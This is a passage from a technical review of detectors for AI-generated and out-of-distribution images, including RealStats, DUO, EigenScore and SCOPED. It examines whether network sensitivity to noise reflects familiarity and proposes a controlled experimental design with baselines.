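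The claim that Δ is positive is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues derive it by assuming that encoders respond weakly to natural changes in a photograph and strongly to unnatural ones. As stated, this assumption doesn't imply that Δ is positive. A linear encoder could respond at a rate of 0.1 to natural changes and 1 to unnatural ones, but its Jacobian would be the same for every image, so Δ would be zero.

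### Scores that allow either direction

Zisman and Shaham avoid choosing a score direction. Their detector, RealStats, flags images whose similarity is unusually low *or* unusually high for a photograph. If F is the share of reference photographs with a similarity no higher than that of the new image, the score is

p = 2 × min(F, 1 − F).

With 1,000 reference photographs, an image gets p = 0.02 if its similarity is higher than that of only 10 photographs or higher than that of 990. A low p means that few photographs are this extreme, so a Stable Diffusion image can get a low p by being too stable.

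RealStats calculates p for several combinations of six encoders and two noise levels. It keeps a set of K combinations whose results are nearly independent for photographs, then takes the lowest p. Because the lowest of several values is often small by chance, it converts this p to 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If K = 3 and the lowest p is 0.02, the final value is 0.059.

The average AUROC was 0.775, barely above RIGID's 0.769 in the same tests, but the results varied less between generators, with the standard deviation falling from 0.194 to 0.126. A two-sided test prevents the worst failures but is somewhat less accurate on generators for which the usual direction is right, because it also flags unusually stable photographs.

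RealStats also needs reference photographs that resemble the ones it will be used on. When Zisman and Shaham used 1,000 reference faces from one collection and tested the detector on 30,000 faces from another, it still separated photographs from generated faces with an AUROC of 0.79, but p no longer matched the fraction of new photographs that were at least that extreme.

RealStats did much worse in a later retest. In *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, it averaged 0.558 over six benchmarks and fell below 0.5 on three. With a two-sided score, a result below 0.5 means that the generated images tended to have more typical similarities than the photographs. This can happen if generated images vary less than photographs and cluster near the middle of the range, where a two-sided score doesn't help detect them.

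RACE goes back to a fixed direction but uses much weaker noise, with σ = 1/255. It measures the response halfway through DINOv2 to three kinds of noise and compares each with the usual response for photographs. A stronger response counts as evidence that the image is generated. Adding this evidence to the rest of the detector raised the mean average precision over the six benchmarks from 0.898 to 0.954, mainly because of gains on two benchmarks with newer generators, where the rest of the detector was weakest. On GenImage, the noise measurements lowered the score from 0.931 to 0.918. The overall improvement fits Zhou and Wang's finding that RIGID's direction is most reliable when the noise is weak.

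## Diffusion models whose features react more to unfamiliar images

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports an experiment on diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. It comes close to the missing test, in which familiar and unfamiliar images swap roles. The researchers used four models, each trained on a different image collection, and tested each model on the other three collections. A middle layer usually responded more strongly to small changes in unfamiliar images, which is consistent with flattening.

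The detector, also called DUO, combines this response with an older measure, reconstruction error. It needs a diffusion model trained on the familiar images and several hundred of those images for calibration, so someone who has only a network's weights can't use it.

### Why reconstruction error misleads

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training it receives noisy images

y = αx + βn,

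where x is a clean training image, n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α and β set the noise level. The network, or *denoiser*, tries to predict x from y, and training reduces its average squared error. The best possible prediction, D(y), is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

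This suggests a simple detector that adds noise to an image, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on faces should do badly on house numbers. But some images are easy for any denoiser, so they can get a low error even when they are unfamiliar.

Let p be the distribution of familiar images and q that of unfamiliar ones, and let D_p and D_q be the best denoisers for each. The detector uses D_p on everything. Javid and colleagues prove that the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones is

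B + E_q‖D_q(y) − D_p(y)‖²,

B = E_q‖x − D_q(y)‖² − E_p‖x − D_p(y)‖²,

where E_p and E_q are averages over familiar and unfamiliar images. B compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. The other term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser, and it is never negative. Suppose the ideal errors are 10 for familiar images and 4 for unfamiliar ones, and the wrong denoiser adds 3. The unfamiliar images then have an error of only 7, so the detector rates them as more familiar.

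This happened with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Reconstruction error had an AUROC on SVHN of 0.148 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar collection and 0.122 when CIFAR-100 was. To find out why, Javid and colleagues compared these models with one trained on SVHN. The penalty for using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN images had from being easier to denoise.

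### Measuring the response of a middle layer

DUO's sensitivity score starts from a noisy image y and nudges it in 32 random directions v₁, …, v₃₂, each a vector of length 1. For each direction it records how fast the activations φ of a middle layer change:

rⱼ = [φ(y + δvⱼ) − φ(y − δvⱼ)] / 2δ,

with δ = 0.1. Spread over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, such a nudge typically changes each value by about 0.002. Halving δ or raising it by half moved no AUROC by more than 0.001, so the nudges are probably small enough for the Jacobian to predict the response.

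The 32 responses go into a covariance matrix,

C = (1/32) Σⱼ rⱼrⱼᵀ.

The eigenvalues of C measure how much of the layer's movement lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If there were only two nudges, with responses (3, 0) and (0, 1), C would be diagonal with entries 4.5 and 0.5. The larger eigenvalue, 4.5, would measure movement along the first activation. The score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues, averaged over a few noise levels.

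The sum of all the eigenvalues is the average squared length of the responses, which estimates the plain Jacobian norm ‖J‖² divided by the number of input values. Keeping only the largest eigenvalues gives more weight to responses concentrated in a few directions. This seems to help, since DUO's average AUROC fell from 0.897 to 0.862 with the full sum. Like the plain Jacobian norm, both sums measure how far a representation moves rather than how much it turns.

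### Sensitivity and uncertainty about the clean image

For an ideal denoiser, there is an exact link between sensitivity and uncertainty. If Cov(x | y) is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced y, then

Cov(x | y) = (β²/α) ∂D/∂y,

where ∂D/∂y is the denoiser's Jacobian. The koan-like reading "steep where unsure" is accurate: the output changes quickly with y exactly where y leaves a lot of doubt about the clean image.

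Suppose an image is a single number, familiar images are −1 or 1 equally often, and α = β = 1. The ideal denoiser is then D(y) = tanh(y), an S-shaped curve. At y = 0, both clean values are equally likely, so the denoiser predicts 0. The variance of the clean value and the slope of the curve are both 1. At y = 2, the clean value is almost certainly 1, and the variance and slope are both 0.07.

The table gives the averages over the noise for familiar images and for two unfamiliar ones.

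| Clean value | Reconstruction error | Slope of the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 (familiar) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 (unfamiliar) | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 (unfamiliar) | 4.1 | 0.05 |

An image at 0 is halfway between the two familiar kinds. The denoiser often can't determine which kind it came from, so it predicts something in between, which happens to be nearly right. Reconstruction error is therefore low, as it would be for a familiar image, but the steep slope shows that the image is unfamiliar. For an image at 3, the denoiser makes a wrong prediction with high confidence. The slope is lower than for familiar images, but the reconstruction error is nine times as high. These cases are a good reason to combine the two measures, and they show that sensitivity isn't always higher for unfamiliar images.

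Javid and colleagues derive the score direction only for a case like the image at 0, in which familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones lie midway between them. In this case, the unfamiliar images have greater average uncertainty at every noise level, although their reconstruction error is lower when the noise is strong. The researchers acknowledge that any such ordering requires assumptions for other distributions, so the direction DUO uses for real images is an assumption.

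The link between slope and uncertainty strictly applies to the denoiser's output, whereas DUO measures a middle layer. Javid and colleagues argue that later layers can weaken a useful response before it reaches the output. In the two-sheet model, they construct a nearly ideal denoiser whose output responds less to unfamiliar images while an earlier layer still responds more. Similarly, when SVHN was unfamiliar to trained models, their middle layers responded more to it on average, but their output responded about equally or less. The theory therefore predicts the right direction for the middle layer, which it doesn't strictly cover, but does poorly on SVHN at the output, where it should apply most directly.

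### Choosing the layer and noise levels

DUO chooses its settings using 500 familiar images and no unfamiliar ones. *GEPC* (2026), another detector based on diffusion models, follows the same principle. In place of unfamiliar images, DUO uses copies of the familiar ones, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flipped upside down. It measures how well the sensitivity score at each candidate layer separates the originals from the copies, and keeps the layer with the highest average AUROC. The selected layers had average AUROCs of 0.87 for CIFAR-10, 0.82 for CelebA (photographs of celebrities), 0.73 for CIFAR-100 and 0.69 for SVHN.

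DUO then considers five low to moderate noise levels. Heavy noise is unhelpful because it hides the image, so the denoiser is about equally uncertain for every image. At each level, DUO divides the standard deviation of the sensitivity score across familiar images by its mean. It keeps the three levels with the lowest ratios and gives the most weight to the lowest. The rotated and flipped copies also help set the weight of reconstruction error in the final score, which ranges from 21% for CIFAR-10 to 51% for CelebA.

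Choosing the layer this way fixes the direction of the score in advance, because a layer that responded *less* to rotated photographs would get an AUROC below 0.5 and rank below layers that responded more. The main results therefore describe layers picked because they respond more to altered images, and a typical layer might do worse. The rotated photographs have the same colours and much the same texture as the originals, so DUO can't simply be picking the layer that reacts most to a change in texture.

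### Results for twelve pairs of collections

Each test used 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, all at 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives AUROCs, computed by treating higher scores as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Sensitivity alone | Reconstruction alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
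| CelebA | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.558 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.861 | 0.601 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.988 | 0.148 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.501 | 0.697 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.122 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
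| SVHN | CelebA | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.856 | 0.704 | 0.897 |

DUO's average is about six points higher than that of EigenScore, the best earlier method in the comparison, which averaged 0.838. Sensitivity alone would have beaten EigenScore by about two points, and including reconstruction error added the other four.

The AUROC of sensitivity alone never fell below 0.5, but it was no better than guessing when CIFAR-100 was familiar and CelebA unfamiliar. DUO did little better on this pair, scoring 0.544 with three noise levels, 0.509 with one and 0.457 with two. With 500 images of each kind, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the result below 0.5 with two noise levels may be due to chance. Sensitivity was also weak at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-100 was familiar. Adding reconstruction error made detection worse when CIFAR-100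 was familiar and SVHN unfamiliar, because reconstruction error ranked most of those images backwards.

DUO also did well on larger images. With faces from the FFHQ collection as the familiar images, it averaged 0.999 on animal faces and microscope images, compared with 0.826 for GEPC. Its scores were close to chance (0.513 to 0.579) in three tests on recorded movements of simulated robots, where the unfamiliar recordings resembled some of the familiar ones.

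The table also shows that the AUROC of reconstruction error went from 0.148 to 0.993 when CIFAR-10 and SVHN were swapped as the training and unfamiliar datasets. This happened because reconstruction error was higher for CIFAR-10 whichever one the model had trained on. Sensitivity was higher for whichever of these two datasets the model had not trained on. It scored above 0.6 in both directions for five of the six possible dataset pairs, all except CIFAR-100 and CelebA.

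Texture alone can't explain this switch, because the images stayed the same and only the models and their settings changed. This is some of the best evidence so far that sensitivity can depend on the training data, and it suggests that the response is larger for unfamiliar images. However, DUO chose a layer and noise levels separately for each model, which could have contributed to the switch. Repeating the comparison with the same layer and noise levels in all four models would show how much those choices matter.

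### Posterior covariance and score curvature

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the link between slope and uncertainty at the denoiser's output. It sums the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, Cov(x | y), and treats a large sum as a sign of an unfamiliar image. It takes 9.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 for DUO.

The proof by Shoushtari and colleagues doesn't establish the score direction they describe as guaranteed. It shows that a denoiser trained on the wrong distribution has a larger error than one trained on the right distribution when both are given the same images. A detector instead compares one denoiser on two different sets of images, and the unfamiliar set may be easier to denoise. In their own tests, EigenScore averaged 0.869 when they used unfamiliar examples to tune its settings for each pair of datasets, and 0.834 with fixed settings.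 With fixed settings, it also ranked CelebA images as slightly more familiar than CIFAR-100 images (0.448), and DUO's sensitivity score fails on the same pair.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, avoid fixing a direction. A diffusion model also provides an estimate of g, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, and SCOPED computes

T = ‖g‖²/κ,

where the curvature κ measures how quickly that gradient changes around the image. For Gaussian data with mean zero, standard deviation s and d dimensions, T equals ‖y‖²/(ds²). Nearly all samples then have a T close to 1, while a vector twice the usual length has a T of 4 and the most probable point, at the centre, has a T of 0. SCOPED learns which values are usual for familiar images and flags any that are unusually high or low.

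SCOPED averaged 0.892 over nine pairs but scored only 0.477 at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. These results are weak evidence about the effect of training data, because Barkley and colleagues used a single model, trained on CelebA, throughout. "Familiar" meant similar to the images used for calibration, even when the model had never trained on them. Like the detectors based on DINOv2, SCOPED can reverse as the noise level changes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CelebA as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 0.885 at the lowest noise level, 0.280 at a moderate one and 0.867 at the next level tested.

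## How to test whether sensitivity tracks familiarity

In the diffusion experiments, images that were familiar to one model served as unfamiliar images for another, but Javid and colleagues chose a layer separately for each model. A cleaner test would train networks in the same way on different images and measure them all with the same settings. It would also need to rule out other reasons a network might respond more to some images than to others. No experiment so far has done all of this for cosine sensitivity.

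### Two networks and two collections

Suppose network A trains on image collection X and network B trains on collection Y. The networks have the same architecture and training method. Both then process new images from both collections. Each image is familiar to one network and unfamiliar to the other, so image properties such as smoothness and subject affect the familiar and unfamiliar cases equally.

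The table gives invented mean cosine sensitivities.

| | Images from X | Images from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Network A (trained on X) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Network B (trained on Y) | 0.010 | 0.012 |

Tested alone, network A responds more to unfamiliar images (0.006) than to familiar ones (0.004), as flattening predicts. Network B alone responds more to familiar images (0.012) than to unfamiliar ones (0.010), as stretching predicts. Comparing the two shows that both respond 0.002 more to Y, and that B responds more than A to everything. The average response is 0.008 for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the difference within each network comes from the images rather than from familiarity.

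That conclusion relies on comparing differences. If we compare ratios instead, the response to Y is 1.5 times the response to X in network A but only 1.2 times in network B, which would suggest a small effect of familiarity. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, a paper on memory experiments, warns that effects of this kind can appear or vanish when researchers transform their data. Ratios are probably the better choice for small noise. If network B were the same as A except that its Jacobian was twice as large for every image, all its sensitivities would be four times as high, which would change the differences but not the ratios. Researchers should choose between differences and ratios before they see the results.

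AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on how the images rank by sensitivity within each network. We can calculate it separately for A and B, treating high sensitivity as a sign of an unfamiliar image, and average the two. A score that depends only on the image gives each image the same value in both networks. The labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar" swap between networks, so that score's two AUROCs add up to 1 and average 0.5. An average above 0.5 supports flattening, and one below 0.5 supports stretching. In the tests by Javid and colleagues, the average for CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 0.57 for reconstruction error and 0.92 for sensitivity.

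The average AUROC can miss a real effect if the collections are too different. If every network responds far more to Y than to X, the AUROCs will stay near 1 and 0 even if training on Y lowers the response to Y by a third. The ratios would still show the drop, so both are worth reporting.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) provides a precedent for this design. The researchers trained Glow, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is, on either CIFAR-10 photographs or SVHN house numbers. They measured probability in bits per pixel value, with fewer bits meaning a more probable image. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for house numbers, so it rated the unfamiliar images as more probable. The model trained on SVHN correctly rated CIFAR-10 photographs as less probable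 than house numbers, so testing only that model would have made the method appear to work.

Familiarity made a difference. House numbers needed 2.06 bits in the model trained on them, 0.33 fewer than in the model trained on CIFAR-10. But this difference was much smaller than the 1.07-bit gap between the two collections in the CIFAR-10 model.

### Contrast

An image's contrast can change its cosine sensitivity even if its familiarity stays the same. Consider a ReLU network without biases, which are constants that most layers add to their weighted sums. If zero stands for mid-grey, doubling an image's contrast doubles every input value. A ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles, so the doubling passes through every layer and

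h(2x) = 2h(x).

The same units stay switched on, so the Jacobian J doesn't change. Only the length of h doubles, which by the small-noise formula cuts the sensitivity to a quarter. A photograph's sensitivity would drop from 0.004 to 0.001, for example.

For this kind of network, h(2x + δ) = 2h(x + δ/2) for noise δ of any size, so doubling the contrast changes the angle between the clean and noisy representations exactly as halving the noise does. Adding the same noise to two collections with different contrast therefore in effect tests them at different noise levels.

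Common image datasets do differ in contrast. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, pixel variance is 11% to 21% lower in SVHN than in CIFAR-10, depending on the colour channel. If SVHN images were CIFAR-10 images with that much less contrast, their cosine sensitivity would be about 21% higher in a network without biases, whichever dataset it was trained on.

Swapping the training collections cancels this effect only if both networks respond to contrast in the same way, and training on low-contrast images might change how a network responds. Giving all images the same average brightness and contrast before training is safer. Most real networks have biases, and many rescale their activations, so doubling the contrast may not cut the sensitivity to exactly a quarter. Researchers can measure the effect by changing the contrast of a few hundred test images.

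### The choice of coordinates

Cosine similarity also depends on the units in which a network stores its activations. Two images with the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal cosine sensitivities if noise moves each one only along the axis where it is zero, with a squared response of 1 in both cases.

We now multiply the second activation by ten for every image and divide the next layer's weights for that activation by ten. The next layer receives the same total, so every prediction stays the same. The first image still has the representation (1, 0), but its squared response along the second axis is now 100. The second image now has the representation (0, 10). Its squared response is still 1, which we divide by the representation's squared length of 100.

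| | Squared response | Squared length | Response divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Second image | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

The first image is now 10,000 times as sensitive as the second. Stretching the first axis instead would make the second image more sensitive. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions on every input and still differ in which image has the higher cosine sensitivity.

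Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, proves a general version of this. If the next layer applies the weights W to a representation h, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D. Cain applied such changes to a small network trained on CIFAR-10. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of images changed by 0.05 on average. With a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. Cain compared different images rather than images with noisy copies of themselves, so the size of the effect on cosine sensitivity is unknown. The experiments also covered only one layer in small networks, and large transformers may allow fewer such changes.

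In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas prove a similar result for the vectors a classifier uses to represent its labels. One can make the cosine similarity between any two of these vectors 1 or −1 without changing the probabilities the model gives for any input.

In practice, training determines the coordinates. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that in some linear models, cosine similarities depend on regularisation, which discourages large weights during training. Networks A and B should therefore use the same regularisation, because a difference in sensitivity could otherwise come from the regularisation rather than the images.

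Cain suggests *whitening*, which rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. The cosine similarities then don't depend on the initial choice of matrix D. In the example above, whitening on the two images makes their sensitivities equal again. But whitening also gives more weight to directions the network barely uses. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, it would stretch the weakest direction about 50 times as much as the strongest.

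Whitening both networks with an equal mixture of X and Y avoids building familiarity into the measurement. Whitening with only familiar images would magnify the directions in which those images hardly vary, and unfamiliar images may well vary more in those directions. If the result holds with and without whitening, it probably doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Repeated, gradual and missing training

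Two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They scored how similarly the two networks placed each test image relative to the others, with 1 meaning identically. About 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. Unfamiliar images were more likely to score low, so their sensitivities may vary between networks too.

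We therefore need to train several networks on each collection, and more test images can't replace them. With five networks per collection, we can divide each network's response to Y by its response to X. If flattening occurs, the five networks trained on X should have the five highest ratios. If the training data made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252.

Researchers could also vary exposure to Y by training a series of networks in which 0%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the images come from Y, with the total number of images fixed. If familiarity matters, the response to Y relative to X should rise or fall steadily along the series. An accidental difference between two networks wouldn't produce such a trend. The series could also test Benjamin and colleagues' account, in which networks learn more variable features first. A feature found only in Y varies most across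 the training images when half of them come from Y, so sensitivity to it might peak in the middle of the series.

An untrained network shows what the images and the architecture produce without any learning. If untrained networks already respond more to Y than to X, that difference can't be due to familiarity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study in which, under the usual analysis, a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in photographs of people. The paper reports a similar false finding in a language model with random weights, where a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations better than chance.

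One untrained copy is too few to judge whether a trained network's result is unusual. With B untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies allow a p-value just below 0.05. The same paper also recommends comparing against partly trained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels. Shuffled labels are especially useful here because the network sees the same images but can't learn the real classes. An effect that remains with shuffled labels can't depend on learning the real classes, while one that disappears requires more than exposure to the images.

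### Noise levels, layers and the score direction

The audit of RIGID showed that stronger noise can reverse which of two groups of images has the higher sensitivity. The test should therefore start with noise small enough for the Jacobian to predict the response, about 0.05 gray levels for some encoders, and increase it until it is clearly visible. The noisy copies have to stay in memory as floating-point numbers, because saving them as ordinary image files would add a rounding error several times as large as the weakest noise.

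Researchers should also report results for every layer. Twelve layers and five noise levels give 60 AUROCs. With 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, the best of 60 independent, uninformative scores would have an AUROC of about 0.6. Results from real layers are correlated, which reduces the problem, but choosing the best one would still exaggerate the effect. Researchers can either publish all 60 results or choose a setting on one pair of collections and test it on another. They should use the same layer for A and B.

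Researchers should also decide in advance whether higher sensitivity will count as a sign of familiar or unfamiliar inputs. The research group EleutherAI expected a language model's behaviour on anomalous inputs to change after unusually small random changes to its weights. The score based on this idea had an average AUROC of 0.380 over eight datasets, so it tended to rate normal inputs as more anomalous than the anomalous ones. A separate test compared ordinary models with models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Strong noise in the activations changed the misaligned models' behaviour more than the ordinary models', while noise in the weights changed it slightly less. A plausible argument about the direction can therefore be wrong, and a result for one kind of perturbation may not hold for another.

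### File formats and sizes

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, show how strongly file formats can affect a network. They trained a detector on PNG images from the generator Midjourney and on JPEG photographs, and it partly learned to recognise compression. When they tested it on photographs of faces that had never been compressed, it identified 80.5% of them as photographs. This rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and to 100% after heavy compression.

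Image size had a similar effect. A detector trained on 128-pixel images from BigGAN did worst on photographs of about the same size. Removing both differences from the training data raised accuracy on images from other generators by more than 11 percentage points.

The images in both collections should have the same format, compression and original size. Resaving them all as JPEGs helps, but it doesn't erase traces of earlier compression or resizing. One way to avoid these differences is to split a single collection, for example by training A on a random half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and B on the other half.

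### Simpler scores as baselines

Cosine sensitivity might separate familiar from unfamiliar images only because it is related to something easier to measure. The length of the representation is one candidate, since the small-noise formula divides by its square. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines an image classifier in which length strongly influenced a distance-based detector. The detector tended to score images with long representations as unfamiliar and images with short ones as familiar, whether or not they were. Black or other single-colour images often had short representations, so the detector often failed to flag them as unfamiliar. Ignoring length consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks.

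Müller and Hein also reject the general rule that unfamiliar images have shorter representations, so researchers can't correct for length by assuming a fixed difference and should report ‖PJ‖² and ‖h‖² separately. If ranking images by length alone works as well as ranking them by cosine sensitivity, adding noise has no benefit. Length can be a strong baseline. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that length outperforms earlier detectors at a suitable layer, which the method finds by comparing familiar images with altered copies of them.

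For classifiers, confidence is another baseline. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an image's label from uncertainty about whether the image is familiar. Label uncertainty may be high for a blurry photograph of a familiar class and almost zero for an animal missing from the training data. Because classifiers tend to respond strongly near their decision boundaries, cosine sensitivity could mainly measure label uncertainty. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar images with equal confidence would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of label uncertainty.

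Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how well any detector based on representations could do. Such a classifier would be a useful upper benchmark for cosine sensitivity. If cosine sensitivity did better, the response to noise would contain information about familiarity that the classifier couldn't extract from the clean representation.

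The last baseline, compressibility, needs no network. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher probabilities to images that compress into smaller files. Across all the datasets they tested, the correlation between compressed size and log-probability was below −0.9. They also made images of random noise gradually blockier until each was a single colour. The probability rose throughout, even though none of the images resembled the training photographs.

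Subtracting an image's compressed size from the model's score raised Glow's AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. That subtraction makes sense because both quantities are in bits. Cosine sensitivity isn't measured in bits, so comparing familiar and unfamiliar images that compress to the same size would be better.

### Two-sided calibration

Sensitivity might be unusually high for some unfamiliar images and unusually low for others. A two-sided score, like those of RealStats and SCOPED, would flag both. If the typical sensitivity is 0.005, a score based on ratios would treat 0.0025 and 0.010 as equally unusual.

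Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a batch of inputs is familiar using the probabilities that a generative model assigns to them. They repeatedly draw random batches of familiar images that the model didn't train on, and record how far each batch's average log-probability is from the training set's average. They set a threshold distance that 99% of these batches fall within, then flag any new batch whose average is farther away in either direction. The same procedure would work with the logarithm of cosine sensitivity.

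Like Zisman and Shaham's two-sided score, it can fail when the unfamiliar images have typical scores or when the reference images don't resemble the familiar test images.

Two-sided scores also lose the main protection of the crossed design. Suppose images from X compress to 4 bits per pixel value and images from Y to 2. Images from Y are then unusually simple compared with those from X, and images from X are unusually complex compared with those from Y. A two-sided score based on file size would therefore get a high AUROC in both halves of the test without using a network. A two-sided sensitivity score has to beat both this baseline and the same score in untrained networks. Even then, the result would show only that sensitivity is related to familiarity, and it couldn't support stretching over flattening.

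### Separate results for each kind of shift

Averaging the AUROC over many kinds of unfamiliar images can hide opposite effects. If the AUROC is 0.8 for images close to the training data and 0.2 for distant ones, the average is 0.5, and sensitivity appears useless. This could easily happen in a classifier that is steep between its classes and flat far from them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group datasets as near, middle or far according to their distance from the training dataset in CLIP's representations. A dataset's group therefore depends on the training data: SVHN is middle for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but far for those trained on TinyImageNet. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best for near datasets, while scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive as the distance grew.

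New classes and new appearances also need separate tests. Splitting ImageNet by category tests new classes. To test a new appearance, researchers could train network A on the original photographs and network B on copies with every hue shifted, as Benjamin and colleagues did when they studied sensitivity to colour. Each test photograph would then have two versions with the same subject and shapes, and each network would be familiar with only one version.

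### Results that would refute each prediction

The forum post's claim is meant to apply to trained networks in general, so a clear counterexample in one common type of network would refute it. A counterexample would require the two networks' average AUROC to be reliably above 0.5 when high sensitivity is scored as unfamiliar. The effect would also have to grow with exposure, be absent from untrained networks, and remain after researchers match the images for contrast, format and compressibility. An average reliably below 0.5 under the same conditions would refute flattening as a general rule.

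If the average is above 0.5 at some noise levels and below it at others, both general claims are false. Researchers could still make a narrower claim about a particular noise level, but they would have to test it on new networks. An average very close to 0.5 in every layer, at every noise level and for every kind of shift would count against both predictions, provided the study has enough networks to detect a modest effect and the collections are similar enough for AUROC to reveal it. Researchers could decide beforehand, for example, that an average between 0.45 and 0.55 is too close to 0.5 to be useful.

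Pinching and smoothing both concern how strongly a network responds to small changes, so neither explains the result if ‖PJ‖² is the same for familiar and unfamiliar images and only the length of the representation differs. This is true even if one of them predicted the correct score direction. An effect that disappears after whitening would depend on the network's coordinates, and another network with identical predictions might not show it.
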